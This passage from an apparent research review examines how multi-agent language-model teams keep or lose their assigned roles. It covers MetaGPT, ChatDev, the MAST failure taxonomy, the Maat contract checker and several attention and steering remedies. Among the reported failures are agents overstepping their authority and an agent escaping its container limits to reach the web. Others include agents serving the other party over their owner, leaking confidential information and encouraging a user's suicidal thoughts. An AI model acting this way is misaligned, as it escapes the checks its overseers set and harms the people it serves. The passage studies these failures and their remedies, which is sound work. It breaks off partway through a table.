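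Yang and colleagues reduced the rate to about 8% in both teams by changing the model's internal activations as it wrote. They measured how a role instruction shifts these activations, then added the same shift during writing, making it stronger when a detector gave a higher probability of overstepping. This method requires access to the model's internals, whereas adding examples requires only the ability to write a system prompt.

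## MetaGPT and ChatDev: written documents in place of free conversation

In CAMEL, the social media manager slipped out of role by sending back the zoologist's last message, including its label. Agents that don't chat with each other have much less to copy. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) sets up five agents as a small software company in which each agent hands the next a written document instead of discussing the work.

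MetaGPT is modeled on the standard operating procedure, a company's written rules for who is responsible for each step of a recurring job and what form the result must take. Every agent has a profile with its name, job, goal and constraints, and the procedure fixes the order in which the agents work. The agents also have different tools, such as web search for the product manager and code execution for the engineer.

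### One request, five documents

| Agent | Works from | Must produce | Fields or contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | Requirements document | Original requirements, product goals, user stories, competitive analysis, requirement analysis, requirement pool |
| Architect | Requirements document | System design | Implementation approach, package name, file list, data structures and interfaces, order of program calls, anything unclear |
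| Project manager | System design | Task list | One task for each code file, based on what the file is for |
| Engineer | Task list, design and requirements | Code files | The classes and functions named in the design |
| Tester | Code | Unit tests | Short programs that check parts of the code, and fixes for any bugs |

In the published example, a user asks for a Python drawing program, but the product manager's document describes a colour meter, which displays the red, green and blue values of the pixel under the mouse. The document's competitive analysis covers five existing colour pickers. The architect chooses a standard Python library for the window, names the package "color_meter", lists four files and writes under "Anything UNCLEAR" that "The requirement is clear to me." The project manager turns each file into a task. The engineer writes a file in which a button opens a colour chooser,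 and the tester checks that the colour starts as black and can change to white.

Other parts of the example are titled "Drawing App", so the appendix probably mixes documents from two projects. The example still shows a limit of the method. An architect that works only from the requirements document can't tell that the user asked for something else, even though each document has the right form for its author's role.

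Agents publish their documents to a shared message pool that all of them can read, so none has to ask another for information and wait for the answer. Each agent subscribes only to the kinds of document its role needs, which keeps irrelevant text out of its context window, and starts work once all of those documents have arrived. The architect, for example, needs the requirements document but has little use for the tester's output.

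Hong and colleagues prefer documents for two reasons. Free conversation can distort information as it passes from agent to agent, as in the game of telephone, and agents may waste effort on small talk, such as an architect asking the product manager about lunch.

### Why documents leave less to imitate

Documents should also help agents keep their roles, although Hong and colleagues did not test this. A chat message comes from an "I", addresses a "you" and invites a reply in the same style, so a model continuing the pattern can easily write its partner's next line. A requirements document is made up of headings and lists and addresses nobody in particular. The architect's design needs different headings, so if the architect imitated the product manager, a simple program could detect the missing ones.

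Most of MetaGPT's documents also go in only one direction, which should weaken the feedback that Luo and Laban suspect of amplifying small slips. A slip by the product manager can mislead the architect, but it doesn't come back to the product manager as an example to follow.

The documents don't give the agents distinct voices. All five agents can write in the same impersonal style, which is harmless in a software team but unsuitable for an artificial dialogue between a gruff sailor and a receptionist. The fields also don't stop an agent from doing another agent's work under its own headings. For example, an architect can write the finished program under "Implementation approach".

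Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this argument when they counted software tasks in which an agent did another role's work. With the original prompts, such tasks were much rarer in MetaGPT than in ChatDev, a similar team that does use conversation. The difference fits the argument, but the two teams also have different roles, prompts and numbers of messages, so the documents may not be the reason.

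### Adding roles one at a time

Hong and colleagues tested how much the roles helped by starting with the engineer alone and adding other agents. People rated the resulting programs from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the manual corrections each program needed. One correction could change up to three lines.

| Team | Rating | Manual corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
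| Engineer and product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager and architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager and project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

Averaged over only two tasks, the full team cost 51% more than the engineer alone and produced far better programs. But each added agent also wrote a new document, so the improvement may have come from planning before coding rather than from dividing the work between agents. Having one agent write all the documents in turn would have helped separate the two explanations.

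### ChatDev: short conversations with fresh prompts

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the conversation but divides it into short stages. Its agents design, code and test a program in five subtasks, each a conversation between an instructor and an assistant, such as a reviewer and a programmer. The system prompts follow CAMEL's inception prompts, partly to prevent role flipping. A conversation ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged.

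Only the solution passes to the next phase, where the agents start with new system prompts. This should limit the damage from a role flip. If two agents swap jobs while they design the program, their messages are no longer in the history when coding begins, though any effect on the design remains.

ChatDev also lets the assistant briefly question the instructor, which CAMEL's programming prompts forbid. When an instruction is vague, the assistant can ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library, and it carries out the instruction only after the instructor has answered. Qian and colleagues call this a deliberate "role reversal", but only the questioning is reversed, since the assistant still does the work and the instructor still decides what to change. A detector that counted every question from an assistant as a role flip would wrongly flag these exchanges.

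Qian and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured the quality of the software. Their quality score is the product of three numbers: the share of programs without placeholder code, the share that run, and the similarity between the request and the code. Quality fell from 0.395 to 0.309 without the assistant's questions. It fell to 0.221 when no agent's system prompt included a role description, mainly because the share of programs that ran dropped from 88% to 58%.

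The transcripts suggest that the role descriptions mattered because they set standards for the work as well as dividing it among the agents. A programmer whose description included a preference for graphical interfaces built them, while one without a description wrote programs that ran only from the command line. A reviewer described as careful about bugs was more likely to find them.

The ablations of MetaGPT and ChatDev measure software quality, not whether the agents stay in their roles. If a programmer agent took over the reviewer's job, the score would not drop as long as the program ran. A later study of failed runs did check whether ChatDev's agents broke their roles.

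Both systems used far more tokens and time than a single agent. In one test, ChatDev used about 22,900 tokens and 148 seconds per program, and MetaGPT used 29,300 tokens and 154 seconds. GPT-Engineer, which has one agent, used 7,200 tokens and 16 seconds.

It is unclear whether documents or conversation produce better software, because each paper found its own system superior. On seven tasks, Hong and colleagues' raters gave MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues ran both systems on GPT-3.5 and found that 88% of ChatDev's programs worked, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement, since in a separate test on five tasks MetaGPT was rated 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5.

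### The cost of a fixed format

Fixed formats help only if the model can follow them. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analysed the failures of AgentVerse, a system that recruits a team of agents for each task. In one step, the model must list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, format errors left AgentVerse without a final answer and accounted for 22% of its failures on science questions, 53% on general knowledge questions and 57% on mathematics problems.

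Huang and colleagues chose this model because AgentVerse did unusually badly with it, so the figures are not typical of agent teams. The 7-billion-parameter version had similar trouble, but the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions showed much less of it. Larger and newer models should therefore lose far fewer answers to formatting.

*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) compared message formats directly. Its agents answered questions that required several Wikipedia passages and solved programming problems. The agents wrote to each other in free text, in a few labelled slots, or in a strict schema with fields such as status, evidence, confidence and next action. Bai and Shi then used two optimisers, programs that rewrite the system prompts to raise the score. The table shows average scores in per cent.

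| Message format | Original prompts | After first optimiser | After second optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 | 21.3 |
| Labelled slots | 18.6 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Strict schema | 17.9 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

With the original prompts, the strict schema scored about three points lower than free text. With better prompts, it scored higher than free text had with the original ones. When the free-text prompts were rewritten too, the strict schema scored slightly lower than free text after the first optimiser and about three points higher after the second. A developer who adds a schema to an existing team should therefore expect to rewrite the prompts as well.

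Poor communication can't explain the whole initial loss. In one of the four team arrangements, the agents never read each other's messages and a vote decided the answer, yet its average score also fell, from 22 to 17. Filling in the fields may have distracted the agents from the problem, although with scores this low, a few questions could account for much of the difference. Bai and Shi did not measure whether any of the formats kept agents in their roles.

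### A plan fixed in advance

Another drawback of MetaGPT's procedure is that the agents can't change the plan once coding starts. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) used MetaGPT as a baseline for a more flexible system, in which a lead agent and four workers share a task graph, a list of subtasks that records which ones depend on others. The agents add subtasks as they discover them. A second baseline used a task graph that no agent could change after the planning stage.

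All the teams had five agents and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2. They had to find patterns in a table of employee records, repair eight bugs in a signal-processing library, and extend a text-processing library. Each team attempted each task ten times with each model.

| Accuracy | MetaGPT | Fixed task graph | Adaptive task graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 75% | 88% | 96% |
| Debugging | 32% | 44% | 100% |
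| Library extension | 6% | 40% | 40% |
| Overall | 34% | 58% | 80% |

MetaGPT was also the slowest team. It took 11.5 minutes and used 397,000 tokens on average, while the team with the adaptive graph took 3.5 minutes and used 148,000 tokens.

Mieczkowski and colleagues blame the fixed procedure. MetaGPT's architect decides on the files before anyone has run any code, so the team can't adjust its plan when it learns which bugs are present. This is a good explanation for the debugging results, where the fixed task graph also did badly, but it doesn't explain MetaGPT's 6% on the library extension, where the fixed graph did as well as the adaptive one.

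Mieczkowski and colleagues mention another problem that fits that result better. Each MetaGPT agent works from the previous agent's document rather than the existing files, so code can end up where the architect planned it instead of where the task requires it. MetaGPT was built to write new programs from a short request, which puts it at a disadvantage in tasks that start with existing code. The experiment also used the original 2023 version of MetaGPT, so a newer version might do better.

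These results don't show that MetaGPT's agents left their roles. The agents may well have kept to them and still failed, since an engineer that faithfully follows a bad design will write a bad program.

### Checking handoffs by program

With a schema, an ordinary program can check each document before the next agent reads it. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system that compares every handoff with a contract, a file that records what the agents may do and which facts they must preserve. The check uses no language model, so the same handoff and settings always produce the same verdict.

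In a demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount although the contract allows only 10%. The message has all the required fields and the arithmetic is correct, so without Maat's check an invoicing agent sends the discounted bill. Maat stops the handoff because the discount breaks a rule. It can only enforce rules that someone has already written, so a false statement that breaks none of them passes.

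Elina tested Maat in 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital admissions, with 6 to 15 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. She planted errors in the data and scored the runs with and without intervention by Maat. The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows, but three of the scoring programs had counted every early stop as a success, even when nothing was wrong.

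She then read all 94 cases in which Maat had stopped a workflow. Maat had caught the planted error in 45 cases and another real error in 13, and in one case an agent had rightly passed the case on for a decision. The other 35 were false alarms. Most came from faulty settings that Maat had carried over from earlier trials, and eight came from treating a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing information.

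After the correction, scores rose by between 8% and 29% in five workflows and by 1% in software development, where the agents often reread the original specification and caught errors themselves. These figures leave out the runs that Maat stopped without good reason. If those runs count as failures, the teams with Maat did worse than the teams without it in four of the six workflows.

One of Maat's seven checks is meant to detect agents that overstep their declared roles. Elina calls the public evidence for this check limited, and does not report how many breaches it caught or how many false alarms it raised. The six workflows mainly tested whether information was complete, whether names and amounts stayed the same, and whether agents obeyed the contract's rules. The gains are therefore evidence that Maat can stop some bad data, but not that it keeps agents in their roles.

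It is also harder to write rules for role boundaries than for discounts. A program can easily reject a price that comes from any agent except the pricing agent. It can also require every message to name the sender's role, a lighter schema that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested with customers and sellers. But an agent can name its role correctly and still do its partner's job in the next sentence, and a program can detect this only if the breach shows up in a field it can check.

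## MAST: how often agents break their role in failed runs

Most tests of MetaGPT and ChatDev recorded whether the finished software worked. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read the agents' transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. They sorted the failures into 14 types, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), and one type covers agents that break their role. In the current revision, from October 2025, this type accounts for 1.5% of all recorded failures. The share of conversations in which an agent breaks its role is a different measure and could be much higher.

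### From transcripts to a list of failures

Six expert annotators developed the taxonomy from 150 traces (full records of what the agents wrote and did in a run). They started without a fixed list of failures, described each problem in their own words, then compared the descriptions across traces and merged the ones that matched. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an early workshop version of the study, had 18 failure modes in four groups, while the current version has 14 in three. The boundaries between modes are therefore partly a matter of choice.

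To check the definitions, annotators independently labelled the same traces and revised the wording where they disagreed. Their agreement was high, reaching a kappa of 0.88. They then gave the definitions to a model judge, OpenAI's o1, to label far more traces than people had time to read. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from the public data, found 1,642 labelled traces there in August 2026. The traces come from seven systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, HyperAgent, AG2, AppWorld, Magentic-One and OpenManus.

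The o1 judge agreed with the human annotators on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, which is high because most failure modes are absent from most traces. If role breaking is rare, a judge could miss every case of it and still agree with people almost all the time, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well o1 recognises a broken role.

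The table gives each mode's share of recorded failures in the current revision.

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
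| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | No check, or an incomplete one | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect check | 9.1% |

The shares have changed between revisions, so Elina left them out of the Maat paper after finding that the latest figures differed from those in her earlier drafts.

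### What counts as disobeying a role

Cemri and colleagues define this failure mode as an agent not keeping to the responsibilities and constraints of its assigned role, which may lead it to behave like another agent. The definition is broader than role flipping or echoing because it also covers an agent that exceeds its authority without taking over its partner's job.

In the paper's ChatDev example, the chief product officer agent is supposed to work out the requirements with the chief executive, its superior. In some runs, it ended the discussion without the chief executive's agreement and before they had dealt with all the constraints. It still wrote like a product officer, but it had made a decision that belonged to the chief executive.

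The same behaviour also fits "stopping too early", which is in a different group. Many role breaches fit a second label in this way. A programmer that starts planning new features may count as task derailment, and a buyer's agent that accepts a price above its limit has disobeyed its task specification. The judge can give a trace several labels but may not apply every one that fits. If a fifth of the task derailments were really role breaches, the share of role breaches would double to about 3%.

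### Why 1.5% is not a rate per conversation

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so each one is a percentage of all recorded failures, not of runs. If 100 runs contained 500 failures, a share of 1.5% would mean seven or eight role breaches, which could affect seven or eight runs. If the same runs contained only 100 failures, it would mean one or two breaches.

Cemri and colleagues also report how many runs in every 100 contained a role breach. The number ranges from 1 to 45, depending on the set of runs. A developer who relied on the pooled 1.5%, but whose system resembles those at the upper end, would badly underestimate how often its agents break their role.

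Other studies that looked specifically for role breaking found much more of it. Yang and colleagues found it in over 40% of ChatDev's tasks with small models, though this is a share of tasks rather than failures. Echoing between buyers and sellers also occurs in far more than 1.5% of conversations. Most of the systems studied for MAST write software or solve problems, and their agents share a goal, so they have no opposing interests to forget. If one agent does another's work well, a reader may see no failure to record.

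*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a paper about agents that diagnose faults in computer services, also gives 1.5% for disobeying a role. It presents this as the prevalence in its own agents' runs, but the figure matches the current revision of MAST and probably comes from there, so it should not count as a second measurement.

### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues used their findings to change two systems. They first rewrote ChatDev's role prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. In the new prompts, they also told the agents that check the work to look for unusual cases specific to the task.

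The second repair changed the team's structure. ChatDev normally moves through its phases once, in a fixed order. In the new version, the team keeps revising its work until the chief technology officer confirms that the team has dealt with every review or the team reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The other system was a pair of AG2 agents solving school mathematics problems. The first fix was a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The second replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

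| Success rate | Original | Clearer prompts | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.83% |

The percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes on the 32 programs, which included a chess game and a body mass index calculator. A gain of three or five programs is encouraging but could be partly luck. The gains on HumanEval were small, perhaps because ChatDev already solved nearly nine in ten of its problems and they leave little for a team to disagree about.

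It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from clearer roles. The rewritten ChatDev prompts both specified who could end a conversation and called for better checking, and either change could have produced the three extra programs. In the main text, Cemri and colleagues attribute the larger gain, of 15.6 percentage points, to an added check that the program meets the overall goal of the task. In the appendix, they attribute it to the changed structure. These may be the same change, since the new structure is a loop that repeats the review until the work passes. If so, the gain is better evidence for checking the work than for keeping agents in their roles.

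The AG2 results support the same conclusion. With GPT-4, a better prompt for the original pair of agents raised the score by five points, while dividing the work among three specialised agents raised it by less than one. With GPT-4o, the two changes worked about equally well. The gain therefore did not require more sharply defined roles, at least on these problems.

None of these success rates measures whether the product officer stopped overstepping. A rule in the software would prevent that breach more reliably than a prompt, because the program can ignore a junior agent's attempt to end the conversation.

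### Agents with separate owners

Each team in MAST works for one user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) studies agents that represent different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent runs in an isolated container with private documents, tools and instructions, and can reach the others only through messages. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios and uses much newer models than MAST, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

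The resulting taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. None is specifically about role breaking. In the paper's comparison with MAST, the only mode that corresponds to disobeying a role is "environment probing", in which an agent gets around the limits of its container, for example by reaching the web through a route it was not supposed to use.

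This taxonomy therefore puts less emphasis on role violations as a category and more on failures to serve the right side. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents that noticed a discrepancy often failed to act on it and put the other side's satisfaction ahead of their owner's instructions. In one case, a merchant told a shopper's agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days. The agent saw that a warehouse list showed units available and noted the contradiction, but still gave up the purchase.

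This could count as echoing, which covers decisions as well as wording. The shopper's agent still sounded like a shopper, so a judge looking for phrases such as "our hotel" would have passed it. Excessive trust could also explain the agent's decision, even if it knew whom it represented. No agent in the collection went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim.

In another case, a client's agent and a vendor's agent negotiated compensation for a service outage and filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about who was responsible for the outage, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. Withholding information can also be a fault, as when a compliance agent withholds evidence of a breach, but a negotiator that withholds its employer's lowest price is doing its job. A judge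 therefore needs to know each agent's role to tell a fault from good work.

The study identifies which failures occur but doesn't give their rates, partly because each family of models ran in its own agent software, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the model from those of the software. It therefore can't show whether agents with separate owners break their roles more often than teammates do.

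### Agents that debate

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks as debates, on subjects from medicine to programming. They built their taxonomy, also published in October 2026, from the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The agents ran on open-weight models, some very small.

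One debate can have several labels. Failures to correct an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and faulty group decisions, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. The label closest to role breaking is "role/access coordination failure", which applied to 393 debates, or about 12%. It covers cases where the assigned roles, permissions or division of labour caused missing information or poor coordination. The label would also cover an agent that kept to a badly designed role, so the 12% is not a rate of role breaking and can't be compared with MAST's 1.5%.

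Role violations seem less prominent in the debate taxonomy than in MAST, where they have their own entry. The debate taxonomy probably isn't missing a large group of them, because human annotators described the errors in 200 failed debates before seeing any labels, and 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of its detailed categories. Debaters also had less opportunity to swap roles, because in many of the experiments they all had the same role.

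Debaters can lose their independence. Agents agreed too early in 59.6% of the failed debates, and in about a third of them they did so because others agreed, without checking the answer. If one of those agents had the role of sceptic, its agreement would also be a role breach, but in this taxonomy it would count as premature consensus. As in MAST, the label depends on which aspect of the behaviour the classifier picks out.

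Pitre and colleagues also compared teams with and without explicit roles on the same questions, and found no detectable effect on failures. In the ethics task, some teams included a deontologist, who judges actions by moral rules, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results. Averaged over four line-ups of models, these teams were right 61.5% of the time, the same as teams without roles. Letting the agents retrieve documents had a far larger effect. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required combining several facts.

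## The Harvard self-chat experiments: repeating the system prompt and strengthening attention to it

Li and colleagues at Harvard ran 200 eight-round conversations between two copies of the same model, agents A and B, each with a randomly chosen pair of system prompts, and tested B with their probe questions. With LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open-weight model from 2023, B's scores on its own prompt gradually fell while its scores on A's prompt rose. GPT-3.5, from the same period, followed its own prompt more consistently, but its score still fell by about 10%.

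B can only have picked up A's instructions from A's messages, and the fading of B's own prompt doesn't explain why it did. But drift doesn't seem to require a competing instruction. Li and colleagues repeated the test with an empty system prompt for A and concluded that A's instructions did not cause B's drift.

None of the prompts gave the two agents opposing interests, such as those of a buyer and a seller. The results are therefore better evidence about voice and persona than about whether an agent sticks to its assigned job.

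Later work still finds drift in much longer dialogues. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how many instructions a model can follow at once, cites results from SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations. Accuracy in following a single constraint, such as a style or a numerical limit, fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. With several constraints, it fell by more than 38%. Replacing a constraint partway through restored accuracy to its initial level, but it then declined faster.

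### Attention decay

A language model contains many attention heads. Before the model writes a token, each head gives a weight to every token so far and uses these weights to blend information from them. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If the system prompt is the first n tokens, and αᵢ is the weight on token i, the prompt's share of attention is

p = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ.

Li and colleagues tracked p through 12 conversations. The share stayed almost flat while the agent wrote a reply, then dropped sharply by the start of its next reply, after the partner's message had arrived. If every token had equal weight, p would instead shrink with each new token, no matter who wrote it.

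The researchers explain the staircase with geometry. In their simplified model, each token is a vector, and everything the agent writes is a mixture of vectors already in the text. The agent's own words therefore stay within the range of directions set by the system prompt, while the partner's words add new ones. The proof leaves out several parts of a real model. It also guarantees that the partner's words fill the whole space only once there are about 33,000 random tokens, eight times what LLaMA2's context window can hold. The argument is best read as an idealised picture of why a partner's words might matter more than the agent's own.

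Li and colleagues say that they observed attention decay and drift together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. Anything else that builds up from turn to turn, such as the number of partner messages available to imitate, would show the same pattern. The measurements also came from different models, the staircase from a single attention head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and the drift from the 70-billion-parameter chat model.

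An agent's own lapses are another possible cause. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, wrote conversations of up to 50 turns in which the assistant's earlier replies either all obeyed an instruction, such as starting each reply with a certain word, or all broke it. They then had four open-weight models write the next reply. Whether the earlier replies had obeyed the instruction affected the next reply more than how often the user had stated it (once, in every turn or never). The two smaller models often followed an instruction that appeared nowhere in the conversation because the earlier replies had followed it.

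The obedient and disobedient conversations were almost equally long, so dilution of the prompt by a longer conversation can't explain the gap between them. Once an agent slips, its own history contains a bad example, and stronger attention to the system prompt doesn't remove it.

### Split-softmax

Li and colleagues propose split-softmax to counter attention decay directly. It raises the prompt's share of attention while the model runs and needs no retraining. The method replaces that share, p, with pᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. Because p is less than 1, pᵏ is larger than p.

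The method then multiplies the weight on each of the prompt's tokens by pᵏ/p, so that these weights add up to pᵏ but stay in the same proportions. The weights on the rest of the conversation must now add up to 1 − pᵏ instead of 1 − p, so the method multiplies each of them by (1 − pᵏ)/(1 − p).

If the prompt's share of attention has fallen to p = 0.04 and k = 0.5, the new share is √0.04 = 0.2. Each weight within the prompt becomes five times as large, and every other weight shrinks to 0.8/0.96, or about 83% of its former size. If p were 0.64, the new share would be 0.8 and the prompt's weights would grow by only a quarter. The correction is therefore strongest where the prompt has faded most. At k = 1 nothing changes, and at k = 0 all the attention would go to the prompt and none to the conversation.

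Split-softmax's formula does not guarantee the system prompt a minimum share of attention, although *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes it as doing so. If p falls to 0.0001, a k of 0.5 raises it only to 0.01.

### Against repetition and classifier-free guidance

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods. The simpler one, system-prompt repetition, inserts the whole system prompt again before the partner's messages, either every time or with a chosen probability. The partner never sees the repeated text. Repetition requires no access to the model's internals, but it takes up a substantial part of the context window.

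The other is classifier-free guidance, which runs the model twice for every token, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. If P₁(w) is the probability of word w with the prompt and P₀(w) the probability without it, the new probability is proportional to

P₁(w)ᵃ × P₀(w)¹⁻ᵃ,

where a = 1 leaves the prompted model unchanged and larger values strengthen the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Always reply in French" and the reply can begin only with "Oui" or "Yes". "Oui" has a probability of 60% with the prompt and 10% without it. With a = 2, the two words score 0.6²/0.1 = 3.6 and 0.4²/0.9 ≈ 0.18, so the probability of "Oui" rises to about 95%.

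Each method has an adjustable strength, and setting it high can damage the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues therefore asked the agent questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, partway through the conversation. They compared the methods at settings that lowered the MMLU score by the same number of points. To save computation, they used LLaMA2-chat-70B with only five system prompts, one from each category, which gave 20 ordered pairs.

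With all three methods, more stability meant a lower MMLU score. The paper plots this trade-off without giving exact figures, but for any given loss in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the agent at least as close to its prompt as the other two methods did. It was about level with repetition when the loss was small and did better when the loss was larger.

The averages don't show that the methods worked best at different points in the conversation. At settings that lowered the MMLU score by about half a point, classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but became less effective in later rounds. Perhaps the system prompt changed the model's predictions less as the shared history grew, which would have left the guidance little difference to amplify. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later.

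Repeating the system prompt worked best in the late rounds, where drift is worst and which matter most in long conversations. Developers can also use it with any model. But the comparison used five prompts and one old model, so the ranking could easily change with other prompts or models.

### Fixing the instruction's share

Developers can use split-softmax only if they can alter the model's attention weights, which is possible with open-weight models but not with those available only through a company's interface. The same limit applies to the later methods described below, which all change the model's weights or its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes). *Prompting Against Persona Drift* makes this point about several of them and tests only changes to the prompt, so it can't show whether those work better than changes to the model's internals.

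Robinette and colleagues developed a close relative of split-softmax called instruction-guided attention. It computes attention separately for the instruction and for the rest of the text, then blends the two results:

output = 0.6 × (result for the instruction) + 0.4 × (result for the rest).

Ordinary attention produces the same kind of blend, but with weights p and 1 − p instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Split-softmax uses pᵏ and 1 − pᵏ. Instruction-guided attention is therefore cruder than split-softmax, because it keeps the instruction's share at 60% however long the conversation gets and however little of it concerns the instruction.

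To test it, Robinette and colleagues wrote conversations in which the assistant obeyed an instruction until breaking it once, five turns before the end. They measured how often the model obeyed the instruction in its final reply. The table shows averages across conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction repeated after each lapse | Instruction-guided attention |
|---|---|---|---|
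| Gemma 2 27B | 46.4% | 77.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.7% | 63.3% | 41.0% |

The paper's main result, a 79% improvement, is the relative gain from 46.4% to 83.1%. Repeating the instruction, which adds about 30 tokens each time, achieved most of that gain. With the smaller model, instruction-guided attention worsened the results, mainly because the model often gave evasive replies instead of answering the request. The conversations were ready-made questions and answers with no system prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work between two agents.

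### Training a model to stay in character

Reinforcement learning has a model produce many replies, scores them and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play three kinds of people: a patient, a student and a partner in casual conversation. They tested the model in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns with a second agent, such as a therapist or teacher, which they did not train.

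Untrained models playing depressed patients tended to sound cured after a few turns, and simulated students could be persuaded to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. This happened even though the prompts repeated the agents' roles at every step and the software regenerated replies in which an agent dropped its role.

A model judge labelled each line as consistent or inconsistent with the persona, and the share of consistent lines was both the training reward and the main test score. Before training, that share was 0.62 in casual conversation, 0.82 for students and 0.66 for patients. Training raised it by 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6% respectively. These must be relative gains, since adding 58.5 percentage points to 0.62 would give a score above 1. If the trained model started from those scores, it reached about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. Scores stayed high in the longer dialogues. Reinforcement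 learning did better than training the model on example conversations.

This is the most direct evidence that changing a model's weights can preserve a persona between two agents. The model may partly have learned to satisfy the judge, although human ratings of ten dialogues also showed an improvement. A bland line can pass as consistent because it contradicts nothing in the persona, so a high score doesn't guarantee a distinct voice. Abdulhai and colleagues note that real people change their minds, and that their method may penalise a patient for a believable recovery.

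### Limits along the assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the model's default character in its activations. They had three open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average for all roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how much it is behaving like its default self.

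They then had the models talk with users simulated by another model. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation, Llama gradually left its usual character and eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Activation capping prevents such a shift by moving the activations back whenever they leave their normal range along the axis. It reduced harmful and bizarre replies without reducing the models' abilities.

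Capping steadies the default assistant, so it could easily harm an agent with any other role. If chat training pulls a model playing a customer back towards helpful advice, as Luo and Laban suspect, a cap at the assistant end would strengthen that pull. Moving the activations the other way might help. When Lu and colleagues shifted them slightly away from the assistant end, models took on roles such as lawyer more fully and were less likely to present themselves as an AI. Larger shifts often produced a mystical, theatrical style. However, these results came from answers to single questions and didn't test whether an agent keeps an assigned role in conversation.

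### Learned steering against restating the instruction

*DIAL* (October 2026) returns to classifier-free guidance and tries to avoid running the model twice. It trains a small add-on network to imitate the guided model by adjusting the activations at each token. In its speed tests, the model kept 96–99% of its normal output per second with the add-on, compared with 41–86% with classifier-free guidance.

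They also compared it with restating the instruction, in conversations of ten requests. The instruction was to work a theme, such as superhero stories, into every reply. Two model judges scored how strongly the theme came through, from 0 to 2. The overall score also covered fluency and whether the reply did what the user asked.

| Method | Theme score at turn 10 | Overall score at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
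| Instruction in the first message only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
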